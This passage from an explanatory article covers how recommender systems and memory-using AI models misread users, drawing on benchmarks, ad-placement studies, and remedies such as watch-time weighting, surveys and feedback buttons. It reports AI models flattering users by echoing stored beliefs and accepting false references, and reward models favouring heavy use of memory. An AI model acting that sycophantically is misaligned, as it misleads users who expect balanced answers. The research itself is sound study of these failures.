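These rates are higher than a user would meet in everyday life, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. People then checked that the results were realistic. When the researchers swapped the memories between questions at random, the leakage rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of its former level, so most of the leakage comes from particular combinations.

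A case also counts as a failure if any one of three answers is bad. If every case were equally difficult, a failure rate of 53% would mean that only about 22% of individual answers were bad, because

$$1-(1-0.22)^3 \approx 0.53$$

If instead some cases always failed and the rest never did, 53% of answers would be bad. The true figure for a typical model lies between the two. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

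GPT-4o probably leaked so little partly because it made little use of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and almost never missed a helpful fact. Across the 18 models, leaking and missing helpful facts were weakly correlated (−0.38), which suggests that using the right memories and leaving out the wrong ones are largely separate skills.

### Agreeing with what the user already believes

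Suppose an assistant has stored the sentence "User believes gold is the only safe investment," and the user asks how people usually save for retirement. The question is neutral, but the assistant may recommend mostly gold. PersistBench tests for this kind of sycophancy, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed in 59% of cases. The median failure rate was 97.8%. By the same calculation as before, this means that between 72% and 98% of a typical model's answers were bad, so the three-answer rule alone doesn't account for the result.

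Failure rates ranged from 88.9% for health questions to 98.6% for financial questions, although only four of the cases were about money. Models also flattered users when given no memories, but much less often.

OP-Bench has a similar result for false statements. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 for resisting them without memory, but only 38 to 44 with memory. Another kind of sycophancy has less to do with memory. When a user referred to something that had never come up in their conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to go along with it rather than say it had no record of it, even without memory. It scored 26 without memory and 14 to 17 with memory.

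An older recommender could also reinforce people's views by showing them more of what they clicked on. But it had to find an existing article that supported those views, whereas a language model can write one for each user.

### What causes the errors, and what reduces them?

One possible cause is how the assistant searches its memories. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems returned stored facts even when none was relevant, apparently because their designers wanted to avoid missing anything. A system can instead require a minimum similarity between a memory and the question. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested this, the strictest setting they report reduced leakage from 50% to zero, but raised the failure rate on helpful memories from 20% to 97%. It reduced leakage mainly by keeping the assistant from using its memories, including the helpful ones.

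A milder approach was to let a second language model choose the memories. This reduced leakage from 50% to 31%, but raised failures on helpful memories from 19% to 27% and hardly changed sycophancy.

Similarity is a poor test of relevance because a memory can be close to the subject of a question and still have no bearing on it. For OP-Bench's bait questions, the memories that MemU found were on average around 80% similar to the question. The same fault is why people who followed anti-diet accounts saw diet ads. Searching by similarity can't be the only reason assistants misuse memories, though, because models still do so in PersistBench's main test, which inserts the whole list of memories without searching.

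Hu and colleagues therefore also looked inside the models. A language model produces text piece by piece, using weights known as attention to control how much each earlier piece contributes to the next. After adjusting for length, the memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Feng and colleagues found a related pattern in the wording. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant preferences in the memory made words such as "reunion" and "lively" more probable, and the answer drifted towards a party.

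Neither finding proves that attention causes the errors. A model might attend to a memory and still correctly leave it out of its answer. The remedies that Hu and colleagues tested act on the memories before the model writes its answer, and none changes the attention weights directly. The most effective remedies improved the OP-Bench score by up to 20%, but some of them lowered recall by up to 8.5%. Other remedies did not change recall and improved the score by no more than 6.7%.

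In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment, keeping the model and the memories the same and changing only the layout. The model got its memories under headings such as "Health", "Education" and "Finance" instead of in one long list. Another model sorted the memories and could add a heading, such as "Family", if none of the standard ones fitted.

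Across seven models, this reduced leakage on PersistBench by an average of 8.8 percentage points. For DeepSeek V3.2, leakage fell from 69% to 55%. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. With only the standard headings, leakage fell by 5.7 points, and with subheadings by 4.2. The layout of the list therefore causes some leakage, but it isn't the main cause, since most of the leakage remained. Sycophancy barely changed, from 96.5% to about 95%. That makes sense, because a belief about gold is relevant to a question about savings, and sorting it under "Finance" won't make the model treat it more cautiously.

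Feng and colleagues' remedy, RP-Reasoner, makes the model work out what the user meant before it answers. For the person who wants to sleep, it works like this:

1. List the possible intentions, such as "any relaxing audio" and "relaxing audio with a strong rhythm".
2. For each one, write the request that a user with that intention would probably have typed.
3. Rank the intentions by how closely these imagined requests match the real one. Someone who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have mentioned drums, so "any relaxing audio" comes first.
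4. Rank them again by how plausible each is for this user, given the memories.
5. Add the two ranks and choose the intention with the lowest total.

If the second ranking puts rhythmic audio first, the two intentions tie at three points each and the method picks one at random. If the model instead ranks relaxing audio first, because even a lover of loud music wants quiet at night, relaxing audio wins with the lower score, two points to four.

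On RPEval, the share of answers that handled every preference correctly rose from 1.3% to 24%. Feng and colleagues also tried the method on failures from a large commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. This is encouraging, because benchmark questions can be artificial. But in the same test, answers generated without special instructions already handled every preference correctly in 48% of cases, compared with 73% for RP-Reasoner. Because the sample contained only failures, it also can't show how often the method would make a good answer worse.

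The easiest remedy, reminding the model to check whether each memory applied, made its answers worse on the commercial cases. The share of fully correct answers fell from 48% to 13%.

So far there is only indirect evidence on whether models overuse memories because of how companies train them. PersistBench includes two pairs of models in which only one version reasons at length before answering. The reasoning version leaked less in the Kimi K2 pair (49.5% against 61.5%) but more in the Qwen3 pair (91% against 76%). None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without a reward for using memory.

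*Know It, Act on It* (2026) points out that earlier tests of preference-following don't separately check whether a model remembers a preference and whether it acts on it. A model that recommends a steakhouse to a vegetarian may have forgotten the user's diet, or it may have remembered but failed to use that information. A better memory would help only in the first case.

### Do people want their assistant to use its memory?

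A benchmark's designers decide in advance when a memory is relevant, but users may disagree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited ChatGPT users and generated two answers to each question they had really asked, one using the person's own memories and one without them. The final data contains 821 judgements from 87 people.

With ordinary instructions to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of cases and the one without in 41.9%, and the rest were ties. With instructions to use memory as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. People slightly favoured the answer with memory for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the one without it by 59.5% to 30.7%.

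The researchers chose questions for which memory made a large difference to the answer. Their results show that a more personal answer isn't reliably better, but not that people would rather switch memory off, because memory would make little or no difference to the answers to many everyday questions.

Automatic judges choose answers that use memory much more often than people do. Among the clearest cases, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, a language model judge 67%, and a reward model, which scores answers for use in training, 81%. If a company trained an assistant with such scores, it would teach the assistant to mention personal facts more often than people like. The scores would be a proxy objective, as clicks are for a feed, although the study doesn't show that any company has trained its assistant this way.

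The proposed remedy is a reward model based on people's judgements. It compares two answers on features such as whether the memories are relevant and whether the answer assumes too much about the user, and learns how much weight to give each. It predicted people's clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, against 59.6% for the best language-model judge and 55% for always choosing the answer without memory. People can't be predicted perfectly, since when some of them repeated the task three days later, they stuck to their clear preferences only 74% of the time.

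However, the two features with the most weight were unrelated to memory. People preferred answers with more headings and longer answers. An assistant trained on this score might learn to write long replies with many headings before it learned to be tactful. The researchers have only used the model to predict choices, so nobody yet knows how training on its scores would affect an assistant.

### Which ads does ChatGPT show?

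In a shop or a feed, ads and recommendations compete for space on the same page, and ChatGPT now shows ads below its answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that tests began in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had expanded to countries including Canada, Australia, Britain, Brazil and Japan by August. Adults on the Free and Go plans see the ads. OpenAI says that separate systems choose the ads, that the ads don't influence the answers, and that advertisers can't see anyone's conversations.

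ChatGPT chooses ads mainly based on the current conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, it can also use general location and language. If a user has personalised ads switched on, it can use past chats, memories, and the ads that user has clicked on or hidden. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Ads are not supposed to appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics.

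Users have several ways to limit this:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Switch off "Past chats and memory" | Earlier chats and memories no longer affect the ads |
| Switch off "Personalize ads" | Ads continue, but depend on the current conversation |
| Delete ads data | Clears the ad history and inferred topics, but not the chats |
| Use a Temporary Chat | No ads in that chat |
| Choose the ad-free version of the Free plan | No ads, but fewer messages and fewer features |
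| Pay for Plus or Pro | No ads |

Turning off personalisation would fix errors caused by an outdated memory, but not those caused by misinterpreting the current conversation. Hiding an ad doesn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory, so it won't correct false information stored there.

Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics that suit their product. They can't buy exact keywords. The advertisers' version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" then picks the winner, and that advertisers can aim for views, clicks or conversions. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula, so outsiders can't tell how high a bid would have to be to make up for a weak match. In February, the company had said, without mentioning bids, that it would put the most relevant ad first.

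In March, OpenAI reported that few people dismissed the ads and that the ads were becoming more relevant, but gave no figures. A low dismissal rate can mean that people find the ads useful, or that they have learned to ignore them.

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports a test by the marketing-software firm SE Ranking. The firm entered 50,006 commercial prompts into ChatGPT in the United States, with data collected on 23 July 2026, and got 12,974 ads. To judge relevance, it turned each prompt and ad into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar they were. It did the same for ads paired with random prompts, and counted an ad as off-topic if it was no closer to its real prompt than random pairs typically are.

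By this measure, 14.35% of the ads, or about 1,860, were off-topic. The share varied enormously by subject:

| Subject of the prompt | Off-topic ads |
|---|---|
| Pets | 2.6% |
| Travel | 4% |
| Healthcare | 5% |
| Relationships | 51.1% |
| News and politics | 54.2% |

One prompt about dating apps for a serious relationship brought up an ad for the clothing retailer Quince. Another, about subscribing to the newspaper *Star-Ledger*, brought up one for a Texas electricity company. The top advertiser in news and politics was Stannp, which sends advertising by post. Deda suggests that the system linked "subscription" and "publication" with mail, much as a memory system can mistake a bait question for a real one. She also suggests that OpenAI may have too few suitable conversations for some ads, so it places them in loosely related ones. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

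SE Ranking sells a tool that tracks ads in ChatGPT, so it has an interest in making the subject look important. It may also have a grievance, because the ads it bought there brought 1,263 clicks but very few sign-ups. Its comparison with random pairs is still a sensible method, though it may overstate how relevant ChatGPT's ads are, because a manual check found some that passed the test but didn't suit the request. The prompts weren't real people's conversations, so the count doesn't show whether memory makes the ads better or worse.

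The marketing agency Mod Op got a similar result in a much smaller check, *ChatGPT is now an ad platform*. It tried 50 prompts and got ads on 31. It rated 55% of the ads directly relevant and 32% generally relevant, so 13%, or about four ads, were neither.

ChatGPT showed ads on 28.7% of healthcare prompts in SE Ranking's data, although OpenAI says it keeps ads away from personal health topics. Both can be true, since a request to compare electric toothbrushes might count as healthcare without revealing anything personal. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in a similar way, showed ads on only 2.6% of the same firm's healthcare prompts.

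### When should an assistant show no ad?

Microsoft's Copilot also shows ads, and its designers have tried to teach it when to leave them out. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu et al., 2026) describes a system with a "gate" that decides whether an ad would help before any ad is considered. If someone asks which shade of concealer suits them, the gate should block ads, because the assistant can answer the question itself. GPT-5, when prompted to make this decision, allowed an ad on the grounds that the person would probably buy concealer soon.

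In training, the gate gains a point for each correct decision. It loses one point for missing a good opportunity and two for showing an unwanted ad. If *p* is the chance that an ad would be welcome, showing one has the higher expected score when

$$p - 2(1-p) > (1-p) - p$$

which is true when *p* is above 60%. With equal penalties the threshold would be 50%, so the rule is only mildly cautious. Even so, the trained gate wrongly approved ads 39% less often than the prompted GPT-5 did, without missing more good opportunities.

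After the gate, another model turns the conversation into searches for ads and picks three. Zuo and colleagues report that this made the ads 82% more relevant than those from Copilot's previous system. But the same model judged relevance and supplied the rewards in training, so part of the gain may come from the system learning to score well with that model rather than from more relevant ads.

In a 20-day test with Copilot's users, revenue per thousand rose by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. The gate was meant to keep out unwanted ads, but the new system as a whole showed ads far more often than the old one. Neither revenue nor coverage measures whether users wanted the extra ads, though the increase could be good news if the old system had missed many chances to help.

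## What has reduced these errors?

If training on clicks causes bad recommendations, training on a better measure should improve them. Companies have tried training on watch time, survey answers and whether people return to the app, and have added buttons that let users correct the results. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and what to publish.

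### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its recommendations to get views. In YouTube's example, a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video shows another fan doing the same. Each disappointing video still counts as a view, so maximizing views does little to put the real highlights first.

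YouTube then switched to optimizing for the time people spend watching. Views fell by 20% immediately, but YouTube announced in 2012 that total viewing time had risen at once and was still rising. You would expect this pattern if many of the old views had been failed attempts to find something to watch. The rise in viewing time is weaker evidence that people were happier, because a competent system should raise whatever it is optimizing. The number of people who kept coming back also rose in the long run, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

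A model built to predict clicks can learn to predict watch time with one small change. YouTube's engineers used this method in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, and a blog post, *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, works out why it succeeds. The model learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of showings with a click divided by the number without one. In training, a showing without a click counts once, but a click counts as many times as the seconds of viewing that followed. If 20 of 1,000 showings lead to a click, and each click leads to 180 seconds of viewing, the model learns

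$$\text{weighted odds} = \frac{20 \times 180}{980} \approx 3.7$$

The true average is 3,600 seconds divided by 1,000 showings, or 3.6 seconds per showing. In general, if *p* is the probability of a click,

$$\text{weighted odds} = \frac{\text{expected watch time}}{1-p}$$

so the two are almost equal as long as clicks are rare. In the blog post's simulations, they agreed closely at a click rate of 0.1%, but at 50% the odds were twice the true watch time.

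This change deals well with misleading titles. Suppose 10% of people click on a misleading video and leave after 20 seconds, while 3% click on a good tutorial and stay for four minutes. A click model ranks the misleading video first. With the new weights, the misleading video scores 2.2 and the tutorial scores 7.4.

### The trouble with long videos

Using watch time introduced a new error, because long videos get more of it. Someone who gives up on a 20-minute video after two minutes adds 120 seconds of watch time, twice as much as someone who loves a 30-second video and watches it twice.

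Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) report in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* that the pursuit of watch time at the Chinese video app Kuaishou gradually shifted what people saw towards longer videos over 11 months. Models can also exaggerate the pattern. *DVR* (2022) tested several models that predicted too much watch time for long videos and too little for short ones, and they recommended almost no short videos.

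Using the share of a video that people watch has the opposite fault, since almost anyone will finish a 10-second clip. In 2012, YouTube heard from some video makers who had shortened their videos to raise the share watched, and from others who had lengthened them to collect more minutes. It told both groups that changing the length wouldn't necessarily help, because it looked at the total time a viewer spent on the site.

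One remedy is to compare a video only with others of similar length. Zhan and colleagues group videos by length and predict the percentile of a viewing's watch time within its group. Suppose someone watches 28 seconds of a 30-second clip, longer than 90% of viewings in its group, and 100 seconds of a ten-minute video, longer than only 40% of viewings in its group. The clip was the better match. But the method then converts the predicted percentile back into seconds. If the app ranks by those seconds, it still puts the ten-minute video first, because removing the bias from the prediction doesn't change the objective, which is watch time.

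*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The model first predicts what a person will do using only the video's length, the person's habits and the current session. Another part of the model then explains only what this baseline misses. It separates how much the person watches, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. The ranking leaves out how actively people respond, because an active response could be a complaint rather than a sign of enjoyment. In a trial on Shorts, the model raised one of YouTube's main measures of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

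Even a perfect correction for video length doesn't show why someone kept watching. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyzes videos that users had reported, and some viewings lasted longer than the video. Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's work on recommendations, has written that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

Small differences in watch time can have large effects on recommendations. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compared automated accounts that skipped every video after three seconds with accounts that watched for longer, up to a minute, when a video matched an assigned interest in Russia or China. The second group's recommendations stayed closer to the subject throughout. The system should respond this way to real interest, but it records the same watch time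 when someone watches an upsetting video for a minute in disbelief.

### Asking people

To find out whether people liked a video, YouTube asks some viewers to rate it from one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

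Meta asked random viewers of Facebook's short videos to rate how well a video matched their interests on a scale from 1 to 5, according to its paper *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). It used the answers to check its earlier rules for inferring interest and to train a new model.

When the old rules identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. Meta's published accuracy rates imply that about 393 of every 1,000 videos in the survey really were matches, which gives the following picture:

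| Per 1,000 videos | Old rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly identified | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rules were barely useful. Since 39% of the videos were matches, labelling every video "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules, which were right 59.5% of the time. This strongly supports the view that companies had been misreading behaviour.

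However, the new model still relies on behaviour. It takes the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as those of likes or watch time, and learns from the survey how to interpret them. These predictions therefore already contained much of the necessary information, but the old rules combined them badly.

Meta modestly boosted videos with a high predicted match and demoted those with a low one. In a trial with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Better ratings are the minimum to expect from a model trained on survey answers. More surprisingly, total engagement rose by 5.2%, so Meta did not have to give up engagement to improve ratings.

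Kuaishou had a similar but smaller result. Its paper *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* reports that the app shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. Clicks and viewing times would have outweighed these answers if the researchers had mixed them in with the rest of the data, so they gave the answers their own part of the network, which nudges the main model towards ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

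In week-long trials in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. But the survey appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses people who swipe away at once.

Survey answers also depend on the question. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale with one bad option, "not good", and four good ones that go up to "absolutely outstanding". The answers are also hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Such a model can improve a feed on average but will often be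 wrong about what one person thinks of one video.

### Aiming for people to come back

A trick that gets a click today may drive someone away next month, so a company can try to maximize the number of people who return. Cunningham and colleagues report two experiments whose results reversed over time. Facebook removed some of its measures against low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but overtook that of a comparison group within three months. In both cases, the worse feed would have looked better in a two-week test.

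Training a system on such slow results is hard because a single video has very little effect on whether you are still using an app next year. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues looked for a faster substitute at Meta. They asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Two other surveys asked how well a video matched people's interests and whether it had been worth their time. The researchers then added each answer to a model that already predicted from a person's behaviour whether that person would return the next day.

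| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% |

When Meta used predicted answers to the return question in its ranking for 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Complaints fell much more clearly, with reported content down 1.4% and "not interested" feedback down 2.6%. The trial is good evidence that people saw fewer posts they objected to, but Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that it provides little evidence about whether those people will still be visiting in a year.

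The table also shows why return is another proxy objective. Whether people thought a video was worth their time did not improve the prediction of whether they would return. If a company chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return, it will drop the question that comes closest to asking about benefit. People also return for reasons that have little to do with the recommendations, as Hayley Dawe did to stay in touch with other bereaved women. A person who finds what they were looking for may have no reason to return the next day.

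Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with feeds that ignored behaviour and showed posts in chronological order. These feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The experiment shows that removing a flawed objective isn't enough if nothing better replaces it. It doesn't show that predicting engagement had kept the untrustworthy sources out, because the ordinary feeds also filtered for quality.

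### Do the buttons work?

Feedback buttons ought to be the simplest remedy, because they let users point out errors directly. YouTube says people can use them to control their recommendations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested the buttons in 2022 after hearing from many people who had followed YouTube's instructions and still saw unwanted videos.

More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned them to groups, and each group's button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none. Mozilla then compared how often each group got recommendations similar to the videos they had rejected.

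| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The most effective button prevented fewer than half of the bad recommendations, and the button whose label best matches the complaint prevented about one in nine.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reached a very different result with automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly tried to remove that topic using a single kind of feedback. The "not interested" option worked best, removing 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average.

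Both results can be right, because the automated accounts had no other history and pressed the button persistently, while many of Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history. If every press removed 11% of the remaining unwanted videos, it would take 18 presses to remove 88%. That may be tolerable for one topic, but few people would do it for every passing interest. In a survey that accompanied the automated test, 44% of 300 American users didn't know the "not interested" button existed.

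On most platforms, only a few percent of people use such controls, apart from following accounts. Defaults have far more influence. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Even rare feedback can improve recommendations for people who never give any. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dismiss with the small X in the corner, and used it to rank posts for everyone. More people then said that posts were worth their time (up 3.3%), and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. In October 2025, Facebook also announced a "Not Interested" button for Reels. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes the button as a way to help the system learn people's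 interests faster.

### Saying it in words

A sentence can express a preference much more precisely than a button press, which is ambiguous. When David Cohen gave Korean news a thumbs-down, he got the Chinese news. The woman with the camera could write "photography tutorials, but no more camera bags until next year", which no combination of likes and dislikes would express.

Companies have begun to let people see and adjust the interests that recommender systems infer about them. In December 2025, Instagram started to show people the topics it had inferred for their Reels and let them type in topics they wanted more or less of. Spotify has a similar feature, an editable taste profile.

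The participants in the 2024 workshop expected language models to make such tools possible, but they doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. There is little public evidence on the new tools. When the LinkedIn researchers tested an adjustable news recommender, they showed people the controls, which an ordinary app may not do.

### How much effort does it take to steer a feed?

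People can also steer a feed by choosing what to watch. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. As in the model with two selves, a person's reflective side decides whether to start watching, and the impulsive side decides how long to continue. The platform maximizes viewing time and infers each user's type from what they agree to watch.

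Suppose the woman gets a benefit of 10 from a photography tutorial and 9 from a video about a feud between camera brands. The tutorial holds her for 10 minutes and the feud for 20, so the platform prefers to show her feuds. To change this, she has to turn feuds down more than half of the time, and she loses a benefit of 9 whenever she does. If *r*_t and *r*_f are the benefits of tutorials and feuds, this sacrifice pays off only if she plans far enough ahead:

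$$\text{horizon} > \frac{r_t}{r_t - r_f} = \frac{10}{10-9} = 10$$

The horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations she takes into account. If she looks ahead fewer than ten recommendations, she will watch every feud, and the platform will keep showing them. If a feud were worth only 5 to her, a horizon of just over two would be enough for her to skip them. Content is therefore hardest to get rid of when it is almost as good as what the user wants.

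Now add a button that lets her signal disinterest at a small cost in effort, *c*. If *L* is the viewing time of a tutorial divided by that of a feud (here 0.5), and *c* is 0.5, the condition becomes

$$\text{horizon} > \frac{r_t - (L\,r_f - c)}{r_t - r_f} = \frac{10 - (4.5 - 0.5)}{1} = 6$$

The button helps because she can show the platform what she wants without giving up every feud. She can press it and still watch nearly half of them while the platform learns.

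Shirali assumes that people know exactly how much each kind of video is worth to them, and that the platform understands everyone's strategy and responds perfectly. The horizon matters only for people whose tastes are too rare to influence the platform's default. If enough others wanted tutorials, the platform would show them anyway. The model also assumes that the platform treats the button as a clear message. Mozilla's result for "not interested" suggests that YouTube's system gave it much less weight than a clear message would get, so the real burden may be heavier.

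People sometimes also try to improve other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what others saw. On TikTok, readers have organized to promote books by authors from marginalized groups.

In their model, a recommender that learns from a limited sample of behaviour picks up the strongest patterns, such as a large group's taste for bestsellers, and can miss a small group's taste for niche books entirely. The small group then gets bestsellers too. If some members of the large group also engage with a niche book, they can make the small group's pattern strong enough for the system to detect. But if they do this too much, the system will start to treat them as fans of niche books, and their own recommendations will get worse.

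With the right numbers, the protest improves recommendations for some people and worsens them for nobody. The platform also gains, even if its only goal is engagement, because people protest by engaging more.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from the book site Goodreads. They altered the records so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also added one of ten niche books and up to seven older titles by the same authors. A recommender trained on the altered records served the niche readers significantly better, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. The test shows the mechanism can work in a realistic system, but getting 80% of mainstream readers to take part would be hard. A company with enough fake accounts could also use the same method to promote its own books.

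### Who pays for the remedy?

Surveys appeal to companies because they cause little disruption. Only a few users see a question, hardly any of them answer, and in the trials at Meta and Kuaishou engagement rose along with satisfaction. Companies have less reason to publish trials in which satisfaction rose and engagement fell, so these results may make the two goals look more compatible than they are.

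The difficult cases are changes that people like but that reduce a metric the company depends on. YouTube accepted a 20% loss of views in 2012, but it expected longer viewing to bring in more revenue. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. In the Chinese field test of short views, for example, the loss of viewing time was visible within a week, but any long-term gain from the extra returning users was not.

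It helps when the company that pays the cost of reducing these errors also benefits later, as Google did when it showed fewer ads and as advertisers do when they pay for sales that their ads caused.

Buttons and settings leave users to correct the system's errors. This suits companies well, since it costs them nothing when users ignore the controls and gives them free training data when users don't. The controls suit users best when an error is easy to describe and doesn't hurt, such as a child's song in a music profile. They are a much worse remedy after a stillbirth, when a woman may have to press "not interested" many times on the ads she is trying to avoid.
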